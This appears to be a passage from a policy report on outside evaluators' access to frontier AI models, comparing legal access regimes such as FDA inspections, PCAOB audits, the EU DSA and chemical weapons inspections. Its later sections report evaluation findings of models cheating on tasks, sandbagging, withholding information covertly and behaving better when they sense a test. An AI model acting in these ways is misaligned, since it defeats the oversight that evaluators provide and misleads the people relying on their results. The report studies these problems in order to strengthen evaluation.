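The choice matters because custom can lead careful companies to give less access as well as leading careless ones to give more. Suppose six developers give evaluators 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 30 days with a model (invented figures). If they all come to regard the middle value of 10 days as what the law requires, the two that gave 5 days will double their access. But the two that gave 20 and 30 may cut theirs to 10, which would lower the average from about 13 days to 10. A regulator who followed Hand would ask why 30 days was possible at one company and not at the others.

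The wording of a duty can make custom more or less important. "Reasonably necessary" lets a judge reason as Hand did, by comparing what a record would show with the burden and danger of sharing it. Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase that directs the judge to what most of the profession does. If most auditors have accepted a slide presentation and two interviews, a company could cite that practice against an auditor who asks for more. The auditor could cite the act's mention of "best practices" in reply, if somebody has published what those practices are.

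Hand could rule on the tugs only because the cargo owners had lost their coal and wanted compensation. An evaluator who doesn't get a log has no loss it could measure in money, and the people who might suffer from a missed danger will probably never hear about the log. The principle in *The T.J. Hooper* helps evaluators only if somebody has both the right to complain and a reason to.

### What makes an open term settle low or rise

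These cases suggest that five conditions affect how much access evaluators end up getting under an open standard. They get little if companies usually keep giving close to the least they can defend, and more if the access one evaluator obtains becomes normal for others.

| Condition | Likely to settle low | Likely to rise | Test for AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Waits for complaints | Investigates and objects to common practice | Does a developer change its offer after the regulator acts against another? |
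| Publication | Disputes end in private | Reasons are public | Do evaluators cite earlier disputes when they ask for access? |
| Professionals | The company can replace anyone who asks for too much | They can object safely | Do auditors who report refusals keep their clients? |
| Disputes | Only companies can choose which ones to fight | Evaluators or a public body can bring test cases | Who wins the disputes that reach a ruling, and who settled the rest? |
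| Results | Officials check that an access policy exists | Officials check what the evaluator received and could find out | Do reports list the items requested and refused? |

The evidence is strongest for an active regulator as a substitute for court rulings. "Reasonable" security became more demanding with hardly any rulings, because the FTC kept bringing cases and publishing its reasons. In employment law, Dobbin compares federal contractors with other employers. In the 1970s the US government set standards for contractors and enforced them, until the Reagan administration dismantled the system. Most other employers faced only lawsuits from individuals, who often lacked the money to pursue them.

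A regulator can also issue guidance without suing anyone. Waldman describes how California's attorney general published recommendations on how to design and word the "conspicuous" privacy policies that a state law required. Such guidance is quick and cheap, but courts can disregard it, as the judge in *Leopold* did with the enforcement agency's guidelines. An access law could avoid this by requiring courts to consider official guidance.

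Frequent litigation, on the other hand, is a poor safeguard by itself. Judges wrote tens of thousands of opinions on employment discrimination in the period Edelman and colleagues studied, yet they increasingly deferred to employers' structures. Companies appeared in court repeatedly and could plan for the long term, while most employees sued once. Evaluators might do better than employees, because organisations such as METR deal with several developers and could keep track of what each has agreed to. But they could use this knowledge only if their contracts let them share it.

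The current texts meet these conditions unevenly. The European Commission can ask for more with each new request, but other developers and evaluators will learn from those requests only if it publishes them or describes them in its guidance. In Illinois, enforcement is weak and the company chooses its own auditor, but the published audit reports will show some of what auditors saw.

Researchers could use those reports to test the theory. If one auditor gets access in 2028 to internal messages about a release, and most reports mention such messages by 2030, "reasonably necessary" is coming to require more access. If the descriptions grow shorter and more alike, and no auditor gets anything new, the term is probably settling on a low level of access. Redactions will hide some of the evidence, and an auditor may not mention what it never asked for. A regulator could reduce both problems by asking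 auditors to submit a standard list of what they requested, what they received and what the company refused.

The first few years will probably matter most. Waldman argues that companies have a first-mover advantage in interpreting a new law, because regulators and courts can respond only after an investigation or lawsuit, and by then an industry may have bought software and trained staff around one reading. In Illinois, an official statement of what auditors should normally see would have more influence before companies sign their auditor agreements than after the first reports appear.

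## What happened when other regimes left access open?

Other outsiders depended on open access clauses before AI evaluators did. US drug inspectors and the regulators who oversee auditors abroad have worked under them for decades. The EU has recently given researchers and auditors rights against large online platforms, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors into sites that governments would rather keep closed. The wording is fairly similar across these regimes, but the consequences of refusing access differ a lot.

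### Drug factories in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may inspect a drug factory "at reasonable times and within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner". The law lists equipment, materials, containers and labelling among the things investigators may inspect. For prescription drugs, it adds any records, processes and controls that bear on whether the product is lawful. It excludes financial and pricing data, along with most sales and personnel data.

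An earlier version of this law made it a crime to refuse an inspection but also required inspectors to get the owner's permission first. In *United States v. Cardiff* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the law was too vague to punish the head of an apple-processing company who had refused to let inspectors in. Congress removed the permission requirement the next year but kept the word "reasonable".

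The law doesn't mention cameras, so companies and investigators argued about photographs. The FDA's manual told investigators to use a camera like any other equipment and not to ask permission. If a company objected, investigators were to cite two court decisions. Companies' lawyers replied that neither decision settled the question. *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986) concerned pictures that another agency took from an aircraft, and in the other case, about a grocery warehouse, nobody had objected when the photographs were taken. Some companies adopted written policies against photography. What an investigator could record therefore depended partly on the factory's policy and partly on how firmly the investigator insisted.

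The FDA has voluntarily limited its own access to some company records. Under a long-standing policy, its investigators don't ask for the results of a company's internal quality audits during routine inspections, although they may check that the audits took place. The agency feared that companies would stop writing candid audits if inspectors read them. An AI developer could make the same argument for withholding its internal safety reviews.

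#### A bigger penalty and a list of examples

Before 2012, if a company refused an inspection, the FDA could ask a judge for a warrant or seek a prosecution. Both took time, and neither was much use at a factory in India or China. In 2012 Congress provided that a drug counts as "adulterated" if its maker "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection". It is illegal to sell an adulterated drug in the United States, so a company that obstructs an inspector can lose the right to sell a drug even if nothing is wrong with it. Congress extended the provision to medical devices in 2017.

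Congress didn't define "delaying", "denying" or "limiting", but it ordered the FDA to do so in guidance. The agency published a draft almost exactly a year later (Gaffney, 2013, *Obstructing Facility Inspections Can Result in Drugs Being Found Adulterated*) and a final version in 2014. In the current edition, *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024), the FDA says its power extends to whatever is "reasonably necessary to achieve the objective of the inspection". Illinois and Massachusetts also use the phrase "reasonably necessary" in their access clauses for AI.

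The FDA gives examples of conduct that obstructs an inspection. A factory may be delaying if it leaves the investigator in a conference room without the necessary documents or staff. It may be limiting the inspection if it stops production so that nobody can watch, hands over only some of the records, or redacts information the FDA is entitled to see. Hogan Lovells' *FDA expands inspection obstruction guidance to apply to device facilities* notes that the 2022 draft of this edition added examples about electronic records, such as deleting columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over or locking the file so that the investigator can't search or sort it.

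The guidance largely settles the argument about cameras in the FDA's favour. Resisting photography may count as limiting an inspection if the investigator decides the pictures are necessary. A company can still object that photography would damage the product. Other acceptable excuses in the guidance include making an investigator put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area and needing extra time to fetch records from another site.

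None of this binds a court, and a company could argue that a particular photograph wasn't reasonably necessary, but it would risk being unable to sell its drugs while it argued. The FDA has used the power against some blatant obstruction. For example, its warning letter to the Japanese manufacturer Nippon Fine Chemical described employees physically blocking an investigator. It is harder to tell how much more an ordinary inspector sees now than before 2012, partly because the FDA was expanding its foreign inspections at the same time.

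### Auditors of Chinese companies

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms, US and foreign, that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges. Chinese authorities refused to let it inspect freely in mainland China and Hong Kong, sometimes relying on state-secrets laws, according to DLA Piper (2022). Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022) describes a stand-off of more than a decade. Alibaba listed its shares in New York in 2014, and for the next eight years the PCAOB couldn't properly check the work of the auditors who approved the company's accounts.

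A 2013 agreement let the PCAOB request documents for enforcement cases through Chinese regulators, but it later complained that they hadn't cooperated enough. In 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which applies if a foreign authority's position leaves the PCAOB unable to "inspect or investigate completely". If that continued for three consecutive years, the affected companies would be removed from US exchanges, as The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Secures Full Access to Inspect Chinese Audit Firms* explains.

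The act doesn't define "completely". The PCAOB adopted a rule in 2021 setting out what it would consider, and found that December that it lacked complete access in both mainland China and Hong Kong. In August 2022 it signed a protocol with the Chinese authorities that made the word much more specific:

- The PCAOB alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
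- Its inspectors would see complete audit working papers, with nothing removed, and could keep the information they needed.
- They could interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

The PCAOB accepted one restriction. Inspectors could see certain sensitive information, such as personal data, but couldn't take it away.

The PCAOB tested whether the signed protocol gave it access in practice. Its chair, Erica Williams, promised inspectors "on the ground by mid-September", according to Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB gains ‘complete access’ to audit firms in China*. More than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the work of PwC's Hong Kong firm and KPMG Huazhen. China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records* also names KPMG Huazhen. On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its earlier findings that it lacked access.

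In a statement quoted in SEC Actions' *Will China Finally Permit Audit Inspections?* (2022), the PCAOB warned that this was not a "clean bill of health" for the firms. In reports published in May 2023, its inspectors found that in seven of the eight audits they reviewed, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Later that year the PCAOB fined two of PwC's firms in the region a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to training tests.

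#### How much did the threat of delisting matter?

The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) attributes the breakthrough mainly to the leverage Congress gave the board through the act. The timing supports this account, since years of negotiation had failed and the protocol came about 20 months after the act. The threat was also large. Prentice, Yu and Heavey (2022) reported in *US PCAOB says is able to inspect firms in China* that around 200 Chinese companies had faced removal from US exchanges.

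But the PCAOB was describing its own success, and China had other reasons to compromise in 2022, when its economy was weak and its companies needed foreign capital. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made it easier for China to open the remaining audits.

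The word "completely" probably helped too. It gave the PCAOB grounds to reject a deal in which Chinese officials chose the audits or removed pages from the files. If the word had been "appropriate", the PCAOB might have faced more pressure to accept such a deal. The PCAOB also kept its leverage after the agreement, because it can make a new finding whenever a foreign authority obstructs it. Congress increased the pressure at the end of 2022 by cutting the period before delisting from three years to two.

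### Online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on very large platforms and search engines, those that at least about 10% of the EU's population use every month. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access, one to public data and one to data that only the company holds. Article 37 gives auditors access.

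#### Public data

Platforms must give qualifying researchers access to data that anyone can see on the platform "without undue delay", and in real time if technically possible. Researchers need this because reading posts one at a time is too slow for most studies. The platform decides which researchers qualify.

X, formerly Twitter, interpreted almost every part of this duty narrowly. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the Commission's findings. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. It later mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. It asked applicants for more information about one point and then rejected them on another. By May 2024, its acceptance rate was 4.7%.

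Some of the refusals depended on how X read the requirement that researchers use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. X took this to mean research directly and exclusively about those risks, so it could reject someone comparing elections inside and outside the EU. The Commission answered that "solely" restricts what researchers do with the data, and that a study only has to "contribute" to understanding EU risks. It also ruled that researchers don't have to live in the EU, belong to an institution or pay, and that X couldn't use its terms of service to forbid them from collecting public data with their own software. The Commission found no breach in how long X let researchers keep their access.

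In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first such penalty under the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Marsh and Seiling attribute €40 million of this to X's failure to give researchers adequate access to data, and the rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and a poor advertising archive. X, its parent company and Elon Musk each challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026 (Agence Europe, *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*).

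Other researchers couldn't use the European Commission's reasoning at first, because the cover of its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) restricts the document to people who need to know its contents. They could read it only after a US House committee, which considered the decision evidence of censorship, released a redacted copy in January. The Commission published its own 181-page version in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

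In its action plan, X agreed to screen applications faster, provide free access and change its terms. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives it six months from July 2026 to make these changes, followed by an independent audit. A board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit, and the Commission clarified several points that X must take into account in response. If X meets the deadline, researchers will get the required access about three and a half years after the duty took effect.

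TikTok and Meta also disappointed researchers, as X did. The European Commission provisionally concluded that neither company gave them adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta has since made binding commitments about reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions, but they don't cover researcher access (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

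#### Going to court

Researchers can also sue a platform themselves, as Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin organisation that studies elections, has done. Its first attempt, over the 2025 German election, failed. According to heise online's *Data access for researchers*, a Berlin court lifted its initial order against X because the case was not urgent enough, but accepted that DRI could invoke the DSA.

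DRI applied to X for data again on 5 November 2025, this time to study manipulation before Hungary's April 2026 election, and set strict deadlines for a reply. X refused on 12 December. DRI sued five days later, lost in the lower court because the judge thought the case belonged in Ireland, and appealed. On 17 February 2026 a higher Berlin court ordered X to give DRI access to the data until the end of June, without a quota. Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026) quotes a court spokesperson saying the order took effect immediately.

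The ruling clarified what some of the open terms meant in practice. X argued that DRI was an activist organisation and not a research institution, but the court held that civil society groups can be researchers too. It accepted that the data was "necessary" because DRI couldn't have answered its research questions without it. It also thought that researchers should not normally need to apply more than a few weeks before their research began.

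*How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), written by people who work for the organisations that brought the case, calls the right to sue in one's own country essential because few research budgets could cover a case in Ireland. But other German courts don't have to follow the ruling, and it didn't settle exactly what "without undue delay" means. Although DRI won, it got the order 104 days after applying and lost about seven weeks of the period it had planned to study.

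#### Data that only the platform holds

For non-public data, a national regulator decides whether the researcher qualifies and then sends the platform a "reasoned request". The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

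This part of the DSA started slowly because it depended on *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which set out the technical conditions and procedures for access. It requires platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, which helps researchers who would otherwise have to guess what to ask for. It also gives examples of data researchers might request, such as recommendation histories and the results of tests on new features.

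But neither the act nor the regulation defines "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that platforms exploit this gap by interpreting the word to mean anonymised, aggregated numbers in ready-made sets. Such data is of little use to a researcher who wants to read what people wrote.

Regulators can also refuse access. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), one team recounts applying to study TikTok on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Irish officials rejected the request on 19 February 2026. The request failed five of the seven criteria, although two of the team's members had taken part in an earlier pilot on how to run the system. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the Commission and national regulators were still meeting platforms in May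 2026 to help launch the first requests. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* lists mediation, and a possible appeal under Irish law, among the steps that may follow a request.

#### Auditors

Article 37 of the DSA requires each large platform to pay for a yearly audit of its compliance. The company must give the auditor access to "all relevant data and premises" and answer oral or written questions. The Illinois act gives auditors no express right to enter premises or ask questions. If DSA auditors cannot check something, their report must explain why.

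For the first round of audits, which companies published in late 2024, most hired large accounting firms. The auditors interviewed staff, inspected documents, watched employees demonstrate systems and tested samples. They concluded that several platforms were breaching some of their duties, so paying an auditor did not guarantee approval. But several auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the most contested.

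Under the DSA, access to documents didn't solve the problem of vague duties. When the law left a term undefined, auditors often measured the company against a benchmark it had set for itself, an example of what Edelman called legal endogeneity. An auditor of an AI company could similarly see every relevant record and still have no independent basis for deciding whether the company's tests were good enough. The DSA audit reports also seldom show what an auditor asked for and didn't get.

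### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most carefully designed procedure for inspecting secret sites. A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory, including military bases and private factories. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carry it out. The organisation's executive council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

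The convention sets deadlines for the inspected state but leaves open how much it must show. The state may receive as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and it must let inspectors inside the site within 108 hours of their arrival. The inspection may last up to 84 hours, so it should end within about eight days of the team's arrival, unless both sides agree to extend it.

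Within the site, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see, an arrangement called "managed access". The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit chemical analysis to testing whether certain substances are present. It may also let inspectors enter only some of the buildings, which they choose at random. If it gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to address the suspicion in another way. For example, if a base commander won't let inspectors into a room that contains secret radar equipment, they might accept a look through the doorway with the equipment covered, or air samples from the room.

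A state can refuse a particular request, but it can't easily hide the refusal from other members, because the inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received. Those members can suspend the state's rights, recommend sanctions or take the matter to the UN.

#### A procedure that nobody has used

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so nobody can say whether managed access would work against a government determined to hide something. The evidence comes from exercises, including practice inspections that Britain ran at its own military sites while diplomats were negotiating the treaty, and others that the OPCW has organised since. They suggest that inspectors and hosts can find ways to protect secrets, but both sides wanted the exercises to succeed.

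Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. A government that requests one might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and could face a retaliatory request. The treaty also offers quieter ways to ask for clarification. The lack of inspections may therefore mean that states obey the treaty, or only that governments find it too risky to accuse each other.

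Some members have also weakened the procedure at home. The US law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention contains no such exception.

The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections of sites declared by governments, which shows that private companies can tolerate regular visits. Access was harder in Syria after a suspected chemical attack in Douma on 7 April 2018. An OPCW team reached Damascus a week later, but security problems kept it from the first site until 21 April. This mission followed a different procedure from a challenge inspection, but it shows that inspectors' ability to meet a deadline can depend on who controls the route to the site.

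### Why some inspectors got more than others

| Regime | Who inspects | Who first decides what the words cover | What a refusal can cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug inspections | Government investigators | The investigator | The right to sell the drug | Often no notice |
| Auditors of Chinese companies | The PCAOB's own staff | The PCAOB | A place on US exchanges | More than a decade without access, then 20 months to an agreement |
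| DSA, public data | Independent researchers | The platform | A fine or a court order | 104 days from application to order in DRI's second case |
| DSA, non-public data | Researchers approved by a regulator | The regulator | A fine | 80 working days allowed for the first decision |
| DSA audits | Auditors the company hires | The auditor and the company | A fine | Once a year |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspections | International inspectors | Both sides, by negotiation | Suspicion, lost rights or sanctions | Access within 108 hours, untested |

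The wording explains little of the difference. "Reasonable" is at least as vague as anything in the DSA, yet an FDA investigator can usually expect to see a factory on the day of arrival. "Completely" sounds much stronger, but it might have achieved little without the threat of delisting. The FDA and the PCAOB have an advantage that researchers dealing with X lacked, because they can interpret the terms of their own access unless a court overrules them.

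A company has the most to lose from refusing access when the refusal puts its main business at risk. For a long time, X risked only an eventual fine by refusing, and it avoided research that might embarrass it. The FDA can also carry out its threat after a single refusal, without first showing a pattern of bad behaviour, whereas the Commission's case against X relied on months of rejected applications and interviews with more than 20 researchers and experts.

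Independence helps only if the inspector can insist on access. DRI doesn't depend on X for money, but X could use that independence against DRI by calling it activist. DSA auditors have broader access, but the company they audit pays them and can hire someone else later. The DSA tries to limit this risk by restricting other business between auditor and company and by preventing a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. PCAOB inspectors have both independence and power, since audit firms can't choose who inspects them.

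Speed matters more when information loses its value quickly. Audit working papers from 2021 were still worth reading in 2022. An election study loses much of its value if the data arrives after the vote, as does a safety evaluation that comes after the release. A dispute as long as DRI's would use up most of the 120 days between evaluations under the Massachusetts bill. Only the chemical weapons procedure sets short deadlines for a hostile inspection from start to finish, and nobody has had to meet them.

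### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Most of these inspectors work for a government or an international organisation, but METR can't ban the sale of a model or remove a company from a stock exchange. The European Commission's position under the AI Act is more like the FDA's. A private evaluator under the Massachusetts bill would be closer to a researcher applying to X, except that the company would have hired the evaluator.

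Drug inspectors and audit regulators also know fairly well what they are looking for. Drug factories must follow detailed manufacturing rules, and auditors must follow published standards, so an inspector can point to the requirement that makes a record relevant. AI evaluators often work out what to measure as they go, so it is harder for them to prove in advance that they need a particular log.

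Access to an AI model can be dangerous in a way that access to a factory usually isn't, because a stolen copy of the model's weights can do whatever the model can do, while a photograph of a production line might reveal a trade secret. Chemical weapons inspectors face a more similar problem, which managed access addresses by letting the host cover sensitive equipment. That is hard to apply to tests of dangerous capabilities, because the evaluator needs to examine what the developer would most want to cover.

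The strongest threats may also be less believable for AI. The United States could have tolerated removing 200 Chinese companies from its exchanges, although some investors would have lost money. A government might hesitate to ban a model that hospitals, banks and its own officials use every day. If developers expect it to hesitate, a severe penalty might deter them less than a smaller one that officials would readily impose.

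The DSA may soon provide a closer comparison. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, as Peers notes. The extra duties normally begin four months after designation, which would be around December 2026. Researchers will then be able to ask OpenAI for data about the service's risks, and an auditor will have a right to "all relevant data and premises". These rights cover ChatGPT as a search service, so a request for the underlying model's weights would raise a new dispute about what "relevant" means.

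## What access do AI evaluators get when it is negotiated?

Private evaluators mostly get access by agreement with the company whose model they want to test. The Illinois act gives them no right to access a model, and under the EU's AI Act only the Commission can demand access. How much access an evaluator gets therefore depends on how much each side wants a deal and what each would have without one.

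### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

Most divorcing couples settle without a trial, but the law still affects what they agree to. Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser explained why in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979). The least each parent will accept is roughly what they expect to get in court. For example, a parent who expects a court to award them every weekend with the children won't accept one weekend a month unless the other parent offers something they value more, such as the house.

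Vague law changes how people bargain. American courts often decided custody according to the child's "best interests", which made their decisions hard to predict. Mnookin and Kornhauser argued that this uncertainty hurts the parent who is more afraid of losing. A parent who can't bear the risk of losing the children may give up money to stay out of court, even if the judge would probably have ruled in their favour. The cost of a trial puts similar pressure on the parent with less money.

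An evaluator usually has a worse alternative to a negotiated agreement than a divorcing parent does. If it rejects the company's terms, it gets no access until the model is on sale, and then only the access any customer can buy. It also loses the contract, data that nobody else can supply, and perhaps the next invitation. METR is a non-profit funded by donations, so it can do without fees, but it can't study unreleased models without the cooperation of the companies that own them.

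A developer that rejects an evaluator's terms can rely on its own tests or look for another evaluator. It may still want an agreement, because outside testing makes its safety claims more believable. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on how the big developers use outside testers, adds that companies may lack the expertise or data to test highly specialised or classified subjects. It also says that few organisations can do this work well, which gives those few some bargaining power.

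#### What would a legal duty change?

Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator values the access it wants at 100 points, and the developer offers less access, worth 60. The evaluator can accept the offer or complain to a regulator. A complaint takes 10 points' worth of time and legal fees, and if it fails, the evaluator gets nothing because the developer has released the model by then. The regulator upholds the complaint half the time if the developer's duty to give access is vague, and nine times in ten if the duty lists what the evaluator wants. An evaluator that complains may also lose future invitations worth 30 points. The table shows the average value of a complaint.

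| | Vague duty | Clear list |
|---|---|---|
| Complaining costs the evaluator future invitations | 50 − 10 − 30 = 10 | 90 − 10 − 30 = 50 |
| Complaining doesn't affect future invitations | 50 − 10 = 40 | 90 − 10 = 80 |

The evaluator should reject the offer of 60 only if the duty is clear and the developer can't punish it for complaining. A developer that understood this would raise its offer to about 80, and the evaluator would get better access without complaining. In the other three cases, the developer could cut its offer and the evaluator would still accept. An evaluator that dislikes risk would accept even less.

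Under a purely voluntary arrangement, the evaluator has no regulator to complain to, so its main threat is to refuse the work and say why.

### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

METR's access to OpenAI's models has changed over time. In April 2025, METR published a preliminary evaluation of o3, a reasoning model it had been able to test for about three weeks before release. METR caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% to 2% of its task attempts. But it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", or deliberately performing badly on a test, so METR might have reported that o3 lacked abilities the model was hiding.

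METR had about four weeks to evaluate GPT-5, which came out that August. OpenAI also supplied reasoning traces and answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model. METR used the traces to look for signs that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming, and some of them included statements that it was being tested. The checklist mattered because traces are poor evidence if the developer has trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless. METR couldn't check most of the answers, but OpenAI had at least committed itself to them.

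OpenAI gave this access on the condition that its communications and legal staff approve METR's report before publication, because METR had seen confidential information. METR disclosed the condition and noted that its other published reports hadn't needed such approval. Readers can't tell what, if anything, the approval process changed. Evaluators may therefore have to give up some freedom to publish in return for deeper access, and a duty that covers only access would leave the terms of publication to negotiation.

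By 2026 METR was getting more access, including to the "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and, for its risk report covering February and March, to internal models from four companies.

#### Short tests at Anthropic

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They acknowledge that recent evaluations have improved, with some evaluators getting reasoning traces and more time, but find that access is still inconsistent and typically lasts days instead of weeks. Much of the information companies give evaluators is also hard to verify.

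In early 2026, Apollo refused to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given it early versions of the model less than two weeks before release. According to the system card (the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and tests), Apollo found no glaring problems, but the model's output often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's real tendencies without many more experiments. Anthropic released the model anyway and published Apollo's reasons. The refusal didn't get Apollo more time, but it kept readers from treating a short test as a passing result.

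#### Voluntary agreements with the US government

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation cannot legally demand a model, but it has been given a lot of access. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to it since 2024. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the companies never released. Developers often gave the center versions with reduced safeguards.

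The companies can withdraw from these agreements at any time, and the center can't block a release. It still has more bargaining power than a private evaluator, because it can draw on classified knowledge that developers lack and companies have political reasons to keep the government happy. Several draft bills would make evaluations compulsory and let the center set conditions on releases. The Next Web suggests that companies cooperate partly to avoid such laws. This is an interpretation of their motives, but it fits Mnookin and Kornhauser's theory if a law that may never pass takes the place of a court.

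#### Has access deepened without a mandate?

The best-known evaluators now see more than they did in early 2025. Reasoning traces and model versions that don't refuse requests have become much easier to get, and some evaluators have seen models that companies use only internally. The time they are given to test has improved less consistently. Access to a model's internal computation remains uncommon, and Apollo was still campaigning for it in May 2026.

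This progress might not have happened without the threat of regulation. The EU published its code of practice in July 2025, and the AI Act's duties for the most capable models took effect the following month, so European regulation may have influenced many of the later deals. Published evaluations also make access look better than it is, because evaluators that companies turned away have no results to publish. METR is among the most respected evaluators, and a less well-known organisation would probably get worse terms.

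### Models that notice they are being tested

Better access in 2026 may not mean better evaluations if models have become harder to test. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, Apollo Research argues that they have. The paper describes evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability may behave better during the test.

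Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested, and an evaluator with access to the raw reasoning can read this. Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning to test whether such thoughts affected its behaviour. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with only an ordinary customer's access can't run this experiment, because it requires rewriting the model's reasoning partway through.

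Evaluators who read only the traces can miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. It also found that suppressing the internal signals associated with being tested increased some kinds of misbehaviour. Outside evaluators would need access to the model's internals, or a control for suppressing those signals, to repeat either experiment.

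Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to receive the model's raw reasoning and intermediate activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune the model. It also proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it or that something else would work as well. As with a list of required access, the company would have to justify any exception.

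Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it specialises in testing models for deception. But much of its evidence comes from experiments that developers ran or helped to run, and those developers had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Apollo has weaker evidence for its claim that evaluators should assume awareness of being tested materially affects every black-box test, because the o3 experiment covers only one model and one kind of behaviour. Awareness may matter much less in tests of whether a model can do a task than in tests of whether it would misbehave, although a model could also hide its abilities.

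Parity has much the same loophole as the EU's draft reference to employees' access, because a company that never examines its model's internals would owe outside evaluators no access to them. Parity would work best alongside a guaranteed minimum level of access.

### The developers' case for flexibility

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, argues that access should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone checking whether a company's results are reproducible needs a model nearly identical to the one the company tested, along with the original prompts and scoring methods. Someone reviewing the company's reasoning mainly needs documents. Someone trying to break through the safeguards should have a model with those safeguards in place.

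The forum also has practical objections. Outside testers differ in quality, and there are no agreed technical standards for comparing their results. Sharing a model with fewer safeguards creates a security risk, and a company may be unable to share the exact conditions of a test without revealing trade secrets. Evaluations also take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues, who favour deeper access, accept that the employees who know how to provide it safely may be too busy. They suggest that companies appoint a liaison and use standard terms to shorten negotiations.

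The forum argues convincingly that access should match the task, but it is less clear about who should decide what access each task needs. It recommends giving evaluators "only the minimum information necessary". In a voluntary deal the developer decides that minimum, and an evaluator may not know enough about the company's records to disagree. For open-ended tests of a model's abilities, the forum says only that a version with limited safety training may be helpful, although without one the evaluator may be measuring the model's refusals rather than its abilities.

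Even so, the forum wants clearer guidelines on what access suits each type of assessment, and many evaluators want something fairly similar. The two sides would probably disagree more about who writes the guidelines and whether companies must follow them.

OpenAI defended its arrangements in *Strengthening Our Safety Ecosystem with External Testing* (2025), saying that it offers to pay outside assessors, never makes payment depend on the results, and reviews what they plan to publish for confidentiality and accuracy. These terms address the crudest way of influencing an evaluator, which is to pay only for favorable results. Assessors may still worry about future invitations, since OpenAI could pay in full for a critical report and then not invite the assessor back.

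### How practice entered the EU code

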